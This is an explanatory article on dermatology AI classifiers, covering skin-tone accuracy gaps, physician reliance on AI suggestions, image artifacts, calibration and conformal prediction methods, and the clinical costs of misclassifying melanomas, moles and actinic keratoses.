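*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford's clinics biopsied between 2010 and 2020. For each lesion on dark skin, the researchers looked for one on light skin with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and similar age, photographed within the same three years. A difference in a classifier's accuracy between the two groups is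 therefore unlikely to come from a different mix of diseases.

They then tested three well-known classifiers of the time. The table shows the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

| Classifier | Original test images | All of DDI | Light skin (I–II) | Dark skin (V–VI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
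| Model trained on HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With thresholds carried over from the original data, ModelDerm detected 41% of cancers on light skin and 12% on dark skin, while DeepDerm detected 69% and 23%. The model trained on HAM10000 classified most lesions as benign regardless of skin tone.

All three classifiers also did much worse on light skin than in their original tests, so skin tone is only part of the explanation. DDI contains many uncommon diseases, and when the researchers removed those, ModelDerm's overall score rose from 0.65 to 0.74. Its gap between light and dark skin also disappeared, but the gaps for the other two remained. ModelDerm was trained on images of white and Asian patients, and the others mostly on images of white patients. The HAM10000 model was at a further disadvantage because its training images were all dermoscopic, while DDI consists of ordinary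 clinical photographs.

A little extra training on DDI images closed the gap between light and dark skin in the two classifiers the researchers could retrain. DeepDerm then scored 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the other model scored 0.74 and 0.77. A training method designed to make algorithms fairer had not closed the gap without new images. These results are good evidence that missing data caused much of the gap. But scores near 0.75 are still mediocre, and the extra images came from the same hospital as the test images.

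Later work generally finds a smaller gap. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, reports an area under the curve 0.07 lower on darker skin. Kunwor and colleagues ran four newer models on DDI and found that balanced accuracy differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst skin-tone groups. The worst group was not always the darkest, and for the network trained on cancer images it was the lightest. The researchers conclude that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone.

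That conclusion may be right, but the comparison behind it is weak. The drop from 62% to 21% comes from sorting images into seven or eight categories, while the skin-tone gap comes from a choice between benign and malignant, where guessing scores 50%. The test also had only 55 to 77 images per skin-tone group, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of about 0.1 between the best and worst groups. The study therefore can't establish whether these models have a skin-tone gap.

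*A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) cites newer datasets from sub-Saharan Africa and India. However, *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* found that datasets from before 2020 remained the main benchmarks in nearly all studies published between 2020 and 2025. *MIFR* (2026) reports that most public datasets still consist mainly of images of lighter skin, and that PanDerm, despite its breadth, does not address differences between demographic groups.

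### How an equally accurate classifier can widen the gap

Even if developers make a classifier equally accurate on all skin tones, its users may still be less accurate on some tones than others, as Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) found in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. Their online experiment included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians from 39 countries.

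The physicians saw photographs from a set of 364 that covered 46 inflammatory-looking diseases, such as eczema, Lyme disease and secondary syphilis. Most lesion classifiers assess moles and tumours instead. For each photograph, a physician typed in up to three diagnoses. If the AI's suggestion differed, the physician could ignore it, add it to the list or make it the leading diagnosis. The website then revealed the correct answer.

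The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of two AI tools. The first was a real classifier that was right 47% of the time. The second was the same classifier after the researchers had secretly corrected 65% of its mistakes, which raised its accuracy to 84%. Physicians knew that the AI was imperfect but not how accurate it was. The main analysis used the first ten diagnoses from 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians.

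Without help, dermatologists included the right disease among their three diagnoses for 38% of images and primary care physicians for 19%. These scores were low partly because the physicians had only one photograph, could not question the patient and had no list of options. Across all participants, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin (types V and VI) than on lighter skin.

Even the weaker tool helped a great deal. This table shows the results for the eight diseases that made up most of the images.

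| | Alone | With the 47% tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists, leading diagnosis correct | 27% | 36% |
| Primary care physicians, leading diagnosis correct | 13% | 22% |
| Dermatologists, correct disease anywhere on the list | 37% | 60% |
| Primary care physicians, correct disease anywhere on the list | 17% | 47% |

The 84% tool added about eight more points to the accuracy of the leading diagnosis. Primary care physicians who used it scored four points higher than unaided dermatologists, while those who used the 47% tool scored five points lower.

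Physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with an incorrect suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. But when all their own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists adopted an incorrect suggestion as their leading diagnosis 10% of the time, and primary care physicians did so 14% of the time.

The physicians also adjusted slightly to the quality of their tool. On the 236 images where both tools made the same suggestion, dermatologists changed their list 40% of the time with the weaker tool and 47% with the stronger one. Primary care physicians did so 54% and 61% of the time. Since the suggestions were identical, the difference presumably came from the feedback on other images. Seven points is a small response to a 37-point difference in accuracy between the tools, but most physicians had seen only about ten images.

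The order of the buttons mattered about as much. When the button for replacing the leading diagnosis was at the bottom instead of the top, physicians chose it nine percentage points less often, and their leading diagnosis was less accurate, by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 points for primary care physicians.

For the eight main diseases, the weaker tool was right on 58% of images of dark skin and 56% of images of light skin, so it was fair by the usual standard. But when primary care physicians used it, the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin grew by five percentage points. The gap did not grow significantly among dermatologists.

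Suppose a family doctor working alone would misdiagnose 100 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned patients, and the classifier makes the right suggestion for 60 in each group. If the doctor accepts 30 of the right suggestions for light-skinned patients but only 20 for dark-skinned patients, the classifier helps 10 more light-skinned patients than dark-skinned ones, even though it was equally accurate for both groups.

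Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, so they are worse at judging an alternative that the AI proposes. They didn't test this directly, but other results are consistent with it. Primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light, and 67% of all the primary care physicians said they had too little training in diagnosing darker skin. Another possibility is that, on dark skin, more of the classifier's correct answers were for cases the doctor had already diagnosed correctly. Either way, a classifier that is equally accurate on light and dark skin may not benefit patients equally, and only a test with the intended users can measure the benefit.

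Doctors' decisions can also affect which cases end up in future training sets. In the same experiment, both groups of physicians were less likely to recommend a biopsy for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that looks like a rash, when it appeared on dark skin. If doctors do the same in clinics, collections of biopsied lesions will lack some of the cancers on dark skin that are most needed to train future classifiers.

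### Ink, hair and rulers

Surgeons often draw on the skin around a lesion before removing it, and photographs of suspicious lesions may include a ruler. A classifier can learn to associate the ink and rulers with cancer. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a study in which several harmless moles received a more serious label when ink was beside them, and specificity dropped significantly. Wei and colleagues note that scale bars and blur, which people easily ignore, also change a classifier's output.

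Ink doesn't always make a classifier more likely to report cancer. In the ISIC 2019 competition, the top algorithms recognised 71% of melanomas in images without pen marks and 53% in images with them. They labelled 23% of the marked melanomas as moles, compared with 13% of the unmarked ones. Hair mattered most for actinic keratosis, where accuracy was 56% without hair and 36% with it. Accuracy for moles fell from 82% to 35% when they had a crust, perhaps from scratching. These figures compare different lesions, so the marked melanomas may have been harder to classify. Still, a user can't correct for ink by assuming that it always makes a classifier too cautious, so it is safer to photograph a lesion before marking the skin.

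Some clues outside the lesion are legitimate. Tschandl and colleagues found that their network gave more weight to the surrounding skin when it predicted actinic keratosis than when it predicted other diagnoses. Sun damage causes actinic keratosis, so the skin around it is damaged too. After the researchers taught medical students to look for this damage, the students recognised 47.3% of pigmented actinic keratoses, up from 32.5%. Sun damage will remain a useful clue in another clinic because it is part of how the disease arises, whereas ink is useful only where doctors mark the lesions they are worried about.

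### When the label is uncertain

Some labels in training and test sets are doubtful. Pathologists can disagree about borderline melanocytic lesions, which are growths of pigment cells with some features of a mole and some of a melanoma. In DDI, Daneshjou and colleagues counted one such growth as malignant because an extra laboratory test showed that its cells had lost p16, a protein that restrains cell division. The classifier's score depends partly on such decisions.

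Suppose two pathologists disagree about 20 of 100 borderline lesions. A classifier that matched the second pathologist on every lesion would score 80% against the first. Such disagreement also complicates studies of reliance, because a doctor who rejects the classifier's answer on one of those 20 lesions could count as under-relying or as rightly sceptical, depending on which pathologist supplied the label.

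The ISIC 2019 organisers excluded borderline melanocytic lesions from the competition. This makes the scores cleaner but leaves the algorithms untested on some of the lesions for which a dermatologist would most like a second opinion.

Labels based on photographs are even less reliable. Three dermatologists judged the DDI images by eye, and Daneshjou and colleagues compared their majority vote with the biopsies. By majority vote, the dermatologists identified 72% of cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. For common diseases the figures were 93% and 62%. A classifier trained on such labels would learn to call many cancers on dark skin benign. If developers also tested it against visual labels, those errors would count as correct, and the classifier could look equally accurate on all skin tones.

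Datasets can label the same diagnosis differently even when the diagnosis is undisputed. HAM10000 groups Bowen's disease with actinic keratosis, while the ISIC 2019 competition grouped it with squamous cell carcinoma. Two classifiers, one trained on each grouping, could therefore label the same lesion differently, and both would be correct by the standard of their own training sets.

### What a user can learn from the documentation

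A tool's instructions and published studies usually state the type of image it needs, the diagnoses it can return and the lesions it can't assess. A doctor can use this information to identify some unsuitable cases in advance. For example, if the tool can return only diagnoses of pigmented lesions and tumours, its answer on an itchy red rash deserves no weight, however high its overall accuracy.

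A study's list of excluded patients is just as useful, though often harder to find. Wei and colleagues note that Moleanalyzer pro matched dermatologists in a prospective study that excluded everyone with skin type IV or darker. Dermatologists can't assume that the result applies to patients with those skin types.

Skin tone is the most common omission. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that only 2.1% of the images in an evaluation of datasets had a skin-type label. The ISIC 2019 test images had no skin-type labels, so nobody could calculate accuracy by skin tone from them. Pham and colleagues found that dermoscopy studies rarely report sensitivity and specificity by skin type. Developers often describe their image sources vaguely, and many keep both the images and the model private, so outsiders cannot check them.

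Even when a classifier's documentation mentions darker skin, the data behind it may include very few patients who have it. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) describes an earlier tool whose validation data had less than 3% type V skin and a single case of type VI, so its measured accuracy on type VI could only be 0% or 100%. The number of cancers on dark skin in the test data is therefore important to check. The DDI dataset has 48, and a classifier that detected 43 of them would have a measured sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 77% to 97%.

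## When can the percentage on the screen be believed?

Overall accuracy is an average, but many classifiers also show a percentage for each lesion, such as "84% malignant". If that number were reliable, a doctor could follow the confident answers and double-check the doubtful ones. In the classifier's last step, a fixed formula called softmax turns the neural network's raw scores for each diagnosis into percentages that add up to 100%. The formula doesn't ensure that 84 of every 100 lesions scored at 84% are malignant.

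*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains how training can make the percentages too high. During training, a network's penalty shrinks as it gives more probability to the correct answer. Once it classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by raising its confidence. It then gives similarly high percentages on new images, where it makes more mistakes. In the paper's tests, a small network of an older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

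### Checking the percentages

A malignancy score has good probability calibration if, for every value *p*, a share *p* of the lesions with that score are malignant:

$$P(\text{malignant} \mid \text{score} = p) = p$$

To test whether the percentages are accurate, researchers take lesions with known diagnoses, group them by score, and compare the average score in each group with the share that were malignant. A reliability diagram plots the average score on the horizontal axis and the malignant share on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and points below it mean that the scores are too high.

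Suppose a clinic does this for 200 lesions.

| Score | Lesions | Average score | Malignant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 100 | 10% | 6 (6%) | 4 points |
| 25–50% | 40 | 40% | 10 (25%) | 15 points |
| 50–75% | 20 | 65% | 8 (40%) | 25 points |
| 75–100% | 40 | 84% | 24 (60%) | 24 points |

In this clinic, a score of about 84% means a 60% chance of cancer. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of lesions in each bin:

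$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share malignant}(B_m) - \text{average score}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *B<sub>m</sub>* is a bin, |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of lesions in it and *n* is the total. The clinic's ECE is (100 × 4 + 40 × 15 + 20 × 25 + 40 × 24) / 200, or 12.3 percentage points. For classifiers with many diagnoses, researchers usually compare the probability of the top diagnosis with how often that diagnosis is right.

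A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that always returns the overall rate of the condition is perfectly calibrated. In a clinic where 12% of lesions are melanomas, a tool that showed "12%" for every patient would have an ECE of zero. ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes, so small differences between published figures mean little.

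An average can also hide errors in particular groups. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, examined ADAE, the melanoma classifier that won the ISIC competition in 2020. They used a statistical test to look for groups of patients whose scores were too high or too low, and found both kinds of error, mostly overestimates on the competition images. Age was the patient characteristic most strongly linked to these errors. The test doesn't measure how large the errors are. It didn't identify skin tone as a strong factor, but this is weak reassurance because the only data with skin types included 22 lesions on type IV skin and none on types V or VI.

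Some developers knowingly accept inflated scores. The classifier in *Multimodal classification of skin lesions based on lightweight gated low-rank hyper-fusion network* has an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 15 points and overestimates the risk of cancer, because its training penalised missed cancers heavily. Its developers consider this a safe trade-off. But they could have made the tool equally cautious by lowering the score at which it flags a lesion, without exaggerating the percentage that a doctor might repeat to a patient.

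### The usual repair

Developers can correct the percentages after training. The most common method is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax. For a choice between benign and malignant, the new percentage is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

where *z* is the malignant raw score minus the benign one. A displayed 84% corresponds to a *z* of 1.66. With a temperature of 2, *z* falls to 0.83 and the display changes to 70%, while a score of 16% rises to 30%. Temperatures above 1 pull every score towards 50%, and temperatures below 1 push scores towards 0% or 100%. The most likely diagnosis stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled images they kept out of training.

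Temperature scaling often works very well on images similar to those used to fit it. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.9% for a skin lesion classifier after temperature scaling.

An uncorrected percentage can be too low as well as too high. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) tested three networks on images of cervical cells and found all of them underconfident. To correct this, two needed a temperature of about 0.25, the lowest value the researchers allowed. That correction raises 84% to 99.9%.

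Temperature scaling also can't correct a general bias towards cancer. In the clinic's table, a temperature of 4 would bring 84% down to the correct 60%, but it would raise a score of 10% to 37%, although only 6% of lesions with that score were malignant. Platt scaling, an older method, also adds a constant to *z*, so it can move all the scores in the same direction.

Both methods assume that future patients resemble those in the labelled set. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) notes that a medical model that is well calibrated on its developers' data may not be on an independent group of patients. The 0.9% figure for the skin lesion classifier comes from images from the same source as its training data, so it may not hold in another clinic.

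### The same result in different patients

One reason calibration fails is that cancer is more common in some groups of patients than in others. Bayes' rule shows how the positive predictive value (PPV) depends on this:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

Prevalence is the share of lesions that are targets. Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity assesses 1,000 lesions in each of two settings.

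| | 43% are targets | 1% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Target lesions | 430 | 10 |
| Targets flagged | 387 | 9 |
| Harmless lesions flagged | 114 | 198 |
| Chance that a flagged lesion is a target | 77% | 4% |

The same calculation applies to a percentage on the screen, and is easiest with odds. A probability of 84% is odds of 5.25 to 1. Suppose the score is well calibrated where 43% of lesions are targets (odds of 0.754 to 1), but a doctor uses it where 1% are (0.0101 to 1). The correct odds are 5.25 × 0.0101 / 0.754, or about 0.07 to 1, so a lesion scored at 84% has about a 7% chance of being a target. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because dividing *z* by a positive number never moves a score from above 50% to below it.

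This correction assumes that the two settings differ only in how common the target lesions are, not in how lesions look. ADAE's results show that this assumption can fail badly. The competition images included 261 melanomas among 10,982 lesions, or 2.4%. At a threshold that caught 95% of the melanomas, Dominique and colleagues counted 3,157 false alarms, so only about 7% of flagged lesions were melanomas.

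*Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023) tested the ADAE algorithm on 603 lesions that dermatologists at a New York cancer centre had chosen for biopsy. Of these, 95 (16%) were melanomas. ADAE flagged 410 lesions, including 92 of the 95 melanomas, so 22% of the flagged lesions were melanomas.

If ADAE's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, Bayes' rule would have given 38%. But specificity fell from 71% to 37%, probably because dermatologists had already set aside the harmless lesions that were easy to recognise. ADAE's area under the curve was 0.857 in New York and 0.854 on the biopsied lesions from the competition, so it seems to have performed about as well as before on lesions of similar difficulty. A hospital that puts its own prevalence into the formula can therefore still get the wrong answer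 unless the sensitivity and specificity also come from patients like its own.

The study also shows that ranking lesions by risk is different from calibration. After seeing ADAE's scores, the dermatologists ranked the lesions better, but their average estimate of the chance of melanoma rose from 20% to 24%, further from the true rate of 16%.

### Confidence ratings from general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models can also rate their own confidence when asked. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested this on 318 cases from SCIN, a dataset of photographs that patients took themselves. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each gave up to three diagnoses per case and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Three dermatologists had reviewed every case.

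When Gemini gave a diagnosis the top rating, at least one of the three dermatologists had listed the same diagnosis 67% of the time. The figure was 47% for GPT-4o-mini and in between for Claude.

These figures measure agreement with dermatologists, who often disagreed with each other. On a harder subset of 78 cases, one dermatologist's first diagnosis appeared on at least one of two colleagues' lists only 58% of the time. The scoring was also strict. A model that identified a fungal infection but chose the category for the wrong body part got no credit. So the models may be less overconfident than the figures suggest.

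More seriously, the ratings hardly varied from case to case. The models' confidence in their first diagnosis averaged 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5, and their ratings barely correlated with the dermatologists' confidence in the same cases (0.05 to 0.18). A clinic that referred only the patients whose diagnosis had a low rating would miss many of the difficult cases.

Diagnoses with higher ratings matched the dermatologists' diagnoses more often. But this comparison included the models' second and third choices, which usually had lower ratings, so it may mainly show that first choices are better than later ones. Dolphin and Knowles tested only cheap and mid-priced models, so flagship models might do better.

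### Is the image like the training images?

A classifier can also give a separate score for how similar an image is to the training images, using what developers call out-of-distribution detection. The network converts each image into a list of numbers describing its visual features, and the score measures how far this list is from those of the training images. The reliability score in the study by Ventura and colleagues similarly compares an image with its nearest neighbours in the training set at several stages of the network's processing. The melanoma classifier in that study was trained only on melanomas and moles, so a low reliability score may be the only warning that a lesion is something else.

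A high familiarity score does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. A melanoma that looks just like a common mole can score as highly familiar and still be mislabeled.

The scores also fail to flag many images of unfamiliar conditions. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested a new method on two skin datasets. When the researchers set it to accept 95% of images of familiar conditions, it also accepted 74% of images of unfamiliar conditions in one dataset and 56% in the other. A doctor therefore couldn't take the lack of a warning as a sign that the classifier can diagnose the condition.

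The colour of ink on the skin can affect whether a warning appears. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained skin cancer classifiers on images without ink, rulers or colour charts, then tested 40 detection methods on images with ink or charts. Most methods were better at detecting red objects, which resemble the lesions, than black or green ones. For one common method, the area under the curve was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. They also recoloured the charts digitally and found the same pattern, so differences between the original photographs can't fully explain it.

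This is probably because colour varies a lot among the training images, and many familiarity scores give little weight to features that vary a lot. These misses matter because black ink lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 9 percentage points and purple ink by 20.

Efforts to make a classifier work with several cameras may also weaken the warning that an image is unfamiliar. In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) studied networks trained to diagnose from dermoscopic images and discouraged from picking up differences between those images and a set of smartphone photographs. Tran then tested eight familiarity scores, and nearly all were generally higher for the smartphone photographs than for new dermoscopic images. When one image of each type was compared, the main score was higher for the smartphone photograph in about 60% of pairs.

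The networks' features still contained information about the type of image, since a simple model trained on them could separate the two types fairly well. Tran's result applies only to networks with this kind of training, but a hospital should still test a familiarity score on images from its own cameras before relying on it.

### A list with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of possible diagnoses, and guarantees how often the list contains the right one. In a simple version, developers take 99 labelled images that the classifier hasn't seen, note the probability it gives each correct diagnosis, and rank these probabilities from highest to lowest. Suppose the 90th is 15%. For each new patient, the tool then lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If it gives melanoma 60%, mole 25% and seborrhoeic keratosis 10%, the list is "melanoma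 or mole".

If the new patient comes from the same population, the probability given to their correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of landing in the top 90, and then the correct diagnosis is on the list. Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, give the general form:

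$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{correct diagnosis is on the list}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Here *α* is the error rate that the developers choose and *n* is the number of labelled images. With 99 images and an error rate of 10%, the chance that the list includes the correct diagnosis is between 90% and 91%. The guarantee holds even if the classifier's percentages are badly wrong, but a poor classifier produces longer lists. A long list for one patient suggests that the image was hard for the classifier.

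The guarantee is an average over all patients, so it can hide poor results for the most dangerous diseases. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested the method on HAM10000 with 500 labelled images. The lists contained the right diagnosis as often as promised overall, but more often than promised for moles and less often for every other category, including melanoma.

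The guarantee also averages over all the sets of labelled images that developers might have drawn. An unlucky set can produce lists that miss the right diagnosis too often, according to *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025).

Developers can set a separate cut-off for each group of patients. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) cites a dermatology study in which separate cut-offs kept the guarantee across demographic groups. But each group needs its own labelled images, which are scarce for cancers on dark skin.

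The guarantee no longer holds when new patients differ from those in the labelled set. In a study of tissue slides by Mehrtens and colleagues, the lists fell short of the promised rate on slides from new clinics, and also when the researchers changed the proportion of slides with tumours. A new cut-off based on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee there. A dermatology department that buys a new camera, or starts to accept patients straight from family doctors, would also need new labelled images.

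No cut-off helps with a disease that isn't among the classifier's possible outputs. Bhattacharyya and colleagues removed images labelled "unknown" before testing their lists on the ISIC 2019 data. In a clinic, a patient with one of those conditions would get a list that couldn't contain the right answer.

Lists are also less useful for triage, where the choice is between benign and malignant. A list is informative only if it names just one of them, since a list with both is always right but doesn't help the doctor choose. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a tool could meet a 90% guarantee by listing both for 90% of patients and only the wrong one for the other 10%. When they grouped the seven HAM10000 categories into benign and malignant, most of the lists contained both.

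## What does a wrong answer on a benign or precancerous lesion cost?

Even if the AI's percentages are perfectly calibrated, a doctor who sees a 4% chance of cancer still has to decide whether that is enough to refer the patient. The decision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which can range from a lost afternoon and a small scar to death.

### A melanoma called benign

In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026), a dermatologist gave two general-purpose AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, a photograph and a dermoscopic image of an invasive melanoma, less than 0.8 millimetres thick, on an ear. Both models classified it as a seborrhoeic keratosis and the patient as suitable for discharge. A patient discharged on that basis would have no biopsy, and the melanoma would keep growing until someone noticed a change.

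The harm from such a delay is hard to measure, because researchers can't deliberately leave melanomas in place. The closest evidence comes from patients already diagnosed and waiting for a sentinel node biopsy, in which a surgeon removes the lymph node that the cancer would reach first. *Implications of wait times for sentinel node biopsy on melanoma disease progression* covers 1,625 UK patients listed for this operation between 2010 and 2023. The disease progressed before surgery in 1.54% of those who waited more than 90 days, compared with 0.34% of the others. Among patients treated after 2016, longer waits were also associated with worse survival.

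The researchers put the best limit at 68 days from diagnosis and found that patients who waited longer had about three times the risk of dying from melanoma. That risk estimate is shaky because its confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 8.5 times and the researchers derived the limit from the same data they used to measure the effect. *Role of Sentinel Lymph Node Biopsy for Skin Cancer* reports that the length of the wait made no significant difference to survival among Dutch and Australian patients who had the operation within 100 days. Those patients were treated before today's post-surgery drugs became available.

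All these patients had already had the main tumour biopsied, and usually removed. A melanoma that a classifier labels benign stays in the skin, possibly for years, so the harm is probably greater than either source suggests. Treatment costs give a rough idea of what early diagnosis is worth. *Meta-Analysis of Number Needed to Treat for Diagnosis of Melanoma* (Petty, Ackerson and colleagues, 2020) cites a five-year cost of about $4,600 for melanoma in situ, which is confined to the outer layer of the skin, and about $160,000 for melanoma that has spread to distant parts of the body.

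Many missed melanomas would be early ones. Of the 95 melanomas in the New York study by Marchetti and colleagues, 49 were in situ and only two were at least a millimetre thick.

### A mole called malignant

A patient whose harmless mole is flagged usually faces an appointment, an anxious wait and perhaps a biopsy. In *Impact of Patient's Age and Physician's Professional Background*, Schreieder, Zenderowski and colleagues (2024) list infection, nerve damage and poor wound healing among the risks of removing a lesion. These harms are usually small, but they affect many people, because doctors remove several harmless lesions for every melanoma they find.

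| Who removed or referred the lesion | Lesions removed per melanoma | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pigmented lesion specialists | 5.9 | Petty and colleagues |
| Dermatologists | 9.6 | Petty and colleagues |
| Primary care doctors | 22.6 | Petty and colleagues |
| University dermatologists, Germany | 8.0 | Schreieder and colleagues |
| Office-based dermatologists, Germany | 22.3 | Schreieder and colleagues |
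| Non-dermatologists, Germany | 16.5 | Schreieder and colleagues |

Petty and colleagues pooled 29 papers covering almost 400,000 biopsies and excisions. The German figures come from 118,668 moles and melanomas that one university laboratory examined between 2004 and 2013. Schreieder and colleagues report a range of 4 to 40 in comparable studies.

These ratios reflect the mix of patients as well as the doctor's skill. German office-based dermatologists may have a high ratio partly because they also remove moles for reasons other than suspected melanoma. A low ratio can also be a bad sign, because a doctor who removed only the most obvious melanomas would have a ratio close to 1 but miss many others.

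Age matters even more. *Screening children and adolescents for cutaneous malignant melanoma* reports 66 skin biopsies, done for any reason, per melanoma in patients aged 40 to 59, but 682 in those under 20. A classifier that uses the same threshold for everyone would therefore produce far more false alarms per melanoma in patients under 20.

AI could in principle reduce unnecessary biopsies. In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues report the latest data on DERM from its maker, Skin Analytics, for December 2023 to November 2025. DERM cleared 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists judged benign without a biopsy, but only 23.7% of those that a biopsy showed to be benign. The company concludes that DERM could prevent nearly one in four unnecessary biopsies, but this projection assumes that doctors would not biopsy any worrying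 lesion that DERM cleared, including any cancers among them.

Atypical moles are a harder case because a doctor often can't rule out melanoma without removing the mole. The New York study included 28 atypical melanocytic proliferations, which are borderline growths of pigment cells. ADAE, the study's melanoma classifier, flagged 89% of them. These flags counted as false alarms because the final diagnosis was not melanoma, but after seeing ADAE's scores, the dermatologists still wanted to biopsy 23 of the 28 growths.

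Even pathologists disagree about atypical moles, so a doctor would often want a biopsy of one anyway. A false alarm on an atypical mole therefore does less harm than one on an ordinary mole. A study that counts the two equally makes a cautious classifier look worse than it is.

### An actinic keratosis called harmless

A single untreated actinic keratosis rarely becomes cancer, but estimates of the risk vary widely. Meyer, Stockfleth and colleagues (2026), in *From Molecular Alterations to Risk Prediction*, give a published range of 0.025% to 16% per lesion per year. *Spontaneous regression rates of actinic keratosis* cites a range of 0 to 0.075%, and up to 0.53% in patients who have already had a skin cancer other than melanoma.

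In a large prospective study that Meyer and colleagues cite, 0.6% of actinic keratoses became squamous cell carcinomas within one year and 2.6% within four. At those rates, if a classifier wrongly dismissed 1,000 actinic keratoses and nobody treated them, about 26 would become invasive cancers within four years. About 4% of squamous cell carcinomas spread to the lymph nodes, so roughly one of the 26 would spread there. Between 25% and 60% of actinic keratoses disappear without treatment, although they can return. New ones appear about as often.

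The patient's overall risk is larger than the risk from any one lesion. *Clinical Olsen Grading Does Not Reflect Basal Growth in Actinic Keratoses* cites a ten-year risk of squamous cell carcinoma of 17.1% after a diagnosis of actinic keratosis, compared with 5.7% in similar people without one. The cancer may arise elsewhere on the same sun-damaged skin. A patient who hears only that the patch is harmless may therefore miss out on sun protection advice and a reason to have the rest of their skin checked, which may be more valuable than treating the patch.

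A classifier can also make the more dangerous error of labelling a cancer as precancerous, as DERM did when it labelled three cancers in North West England as actinic keratosis. Meyer and colleagues list signs that should prompt closer monitoring or a biopsy regardless of the first diagnosis, including pain, bleeding, hardening and rapid growth.

### An actinic keratosis called cancer

If a classifier labels an actinic keratosis as a squamous cell carcinoma, the patient may spend weeks worrying about cancer and take up an urgent appointment. The appointment still has some use, because many actinic keratoses merit treatment. By one standard, the label isn't clearly wrong. Meyer and colleagues explain that some specialists prefer to call actinic keratosis an early squamous cell carcinoma in situ, because the two look alike under the microscope and share the same molecular features.

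The larger harm comes from the number of lesions. Up to 60% of light-skinned people over 60 have actinic keratoses, according to *Spontaneous regression rates of actinic keratosis*. A classifier that sent all of these people to an urgent clinic could delay care for patients with melanoma. Doctors can't yet predict which lesions will progress, so *Immunohistological Characterization of Actinic Keratoses with Varying Degrees of Proliferation* describes treating them all as necessary, even though this leads to overtreatment.

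### Does a flagged precancer count as a success?

Studies differ in whether they count a flagged actinic keratosis as a correct detection or a false alarm. Lynch put 20 actinic keratoses among the 100 lesions that a model should not discharge. In the New York study, the only target was melanoma, so the 92% of actinic keratoses that ADAE flagged all counted as errors. ADAE also flagged every basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma, and those flags counted as errors too, even though the patients needed treatment.

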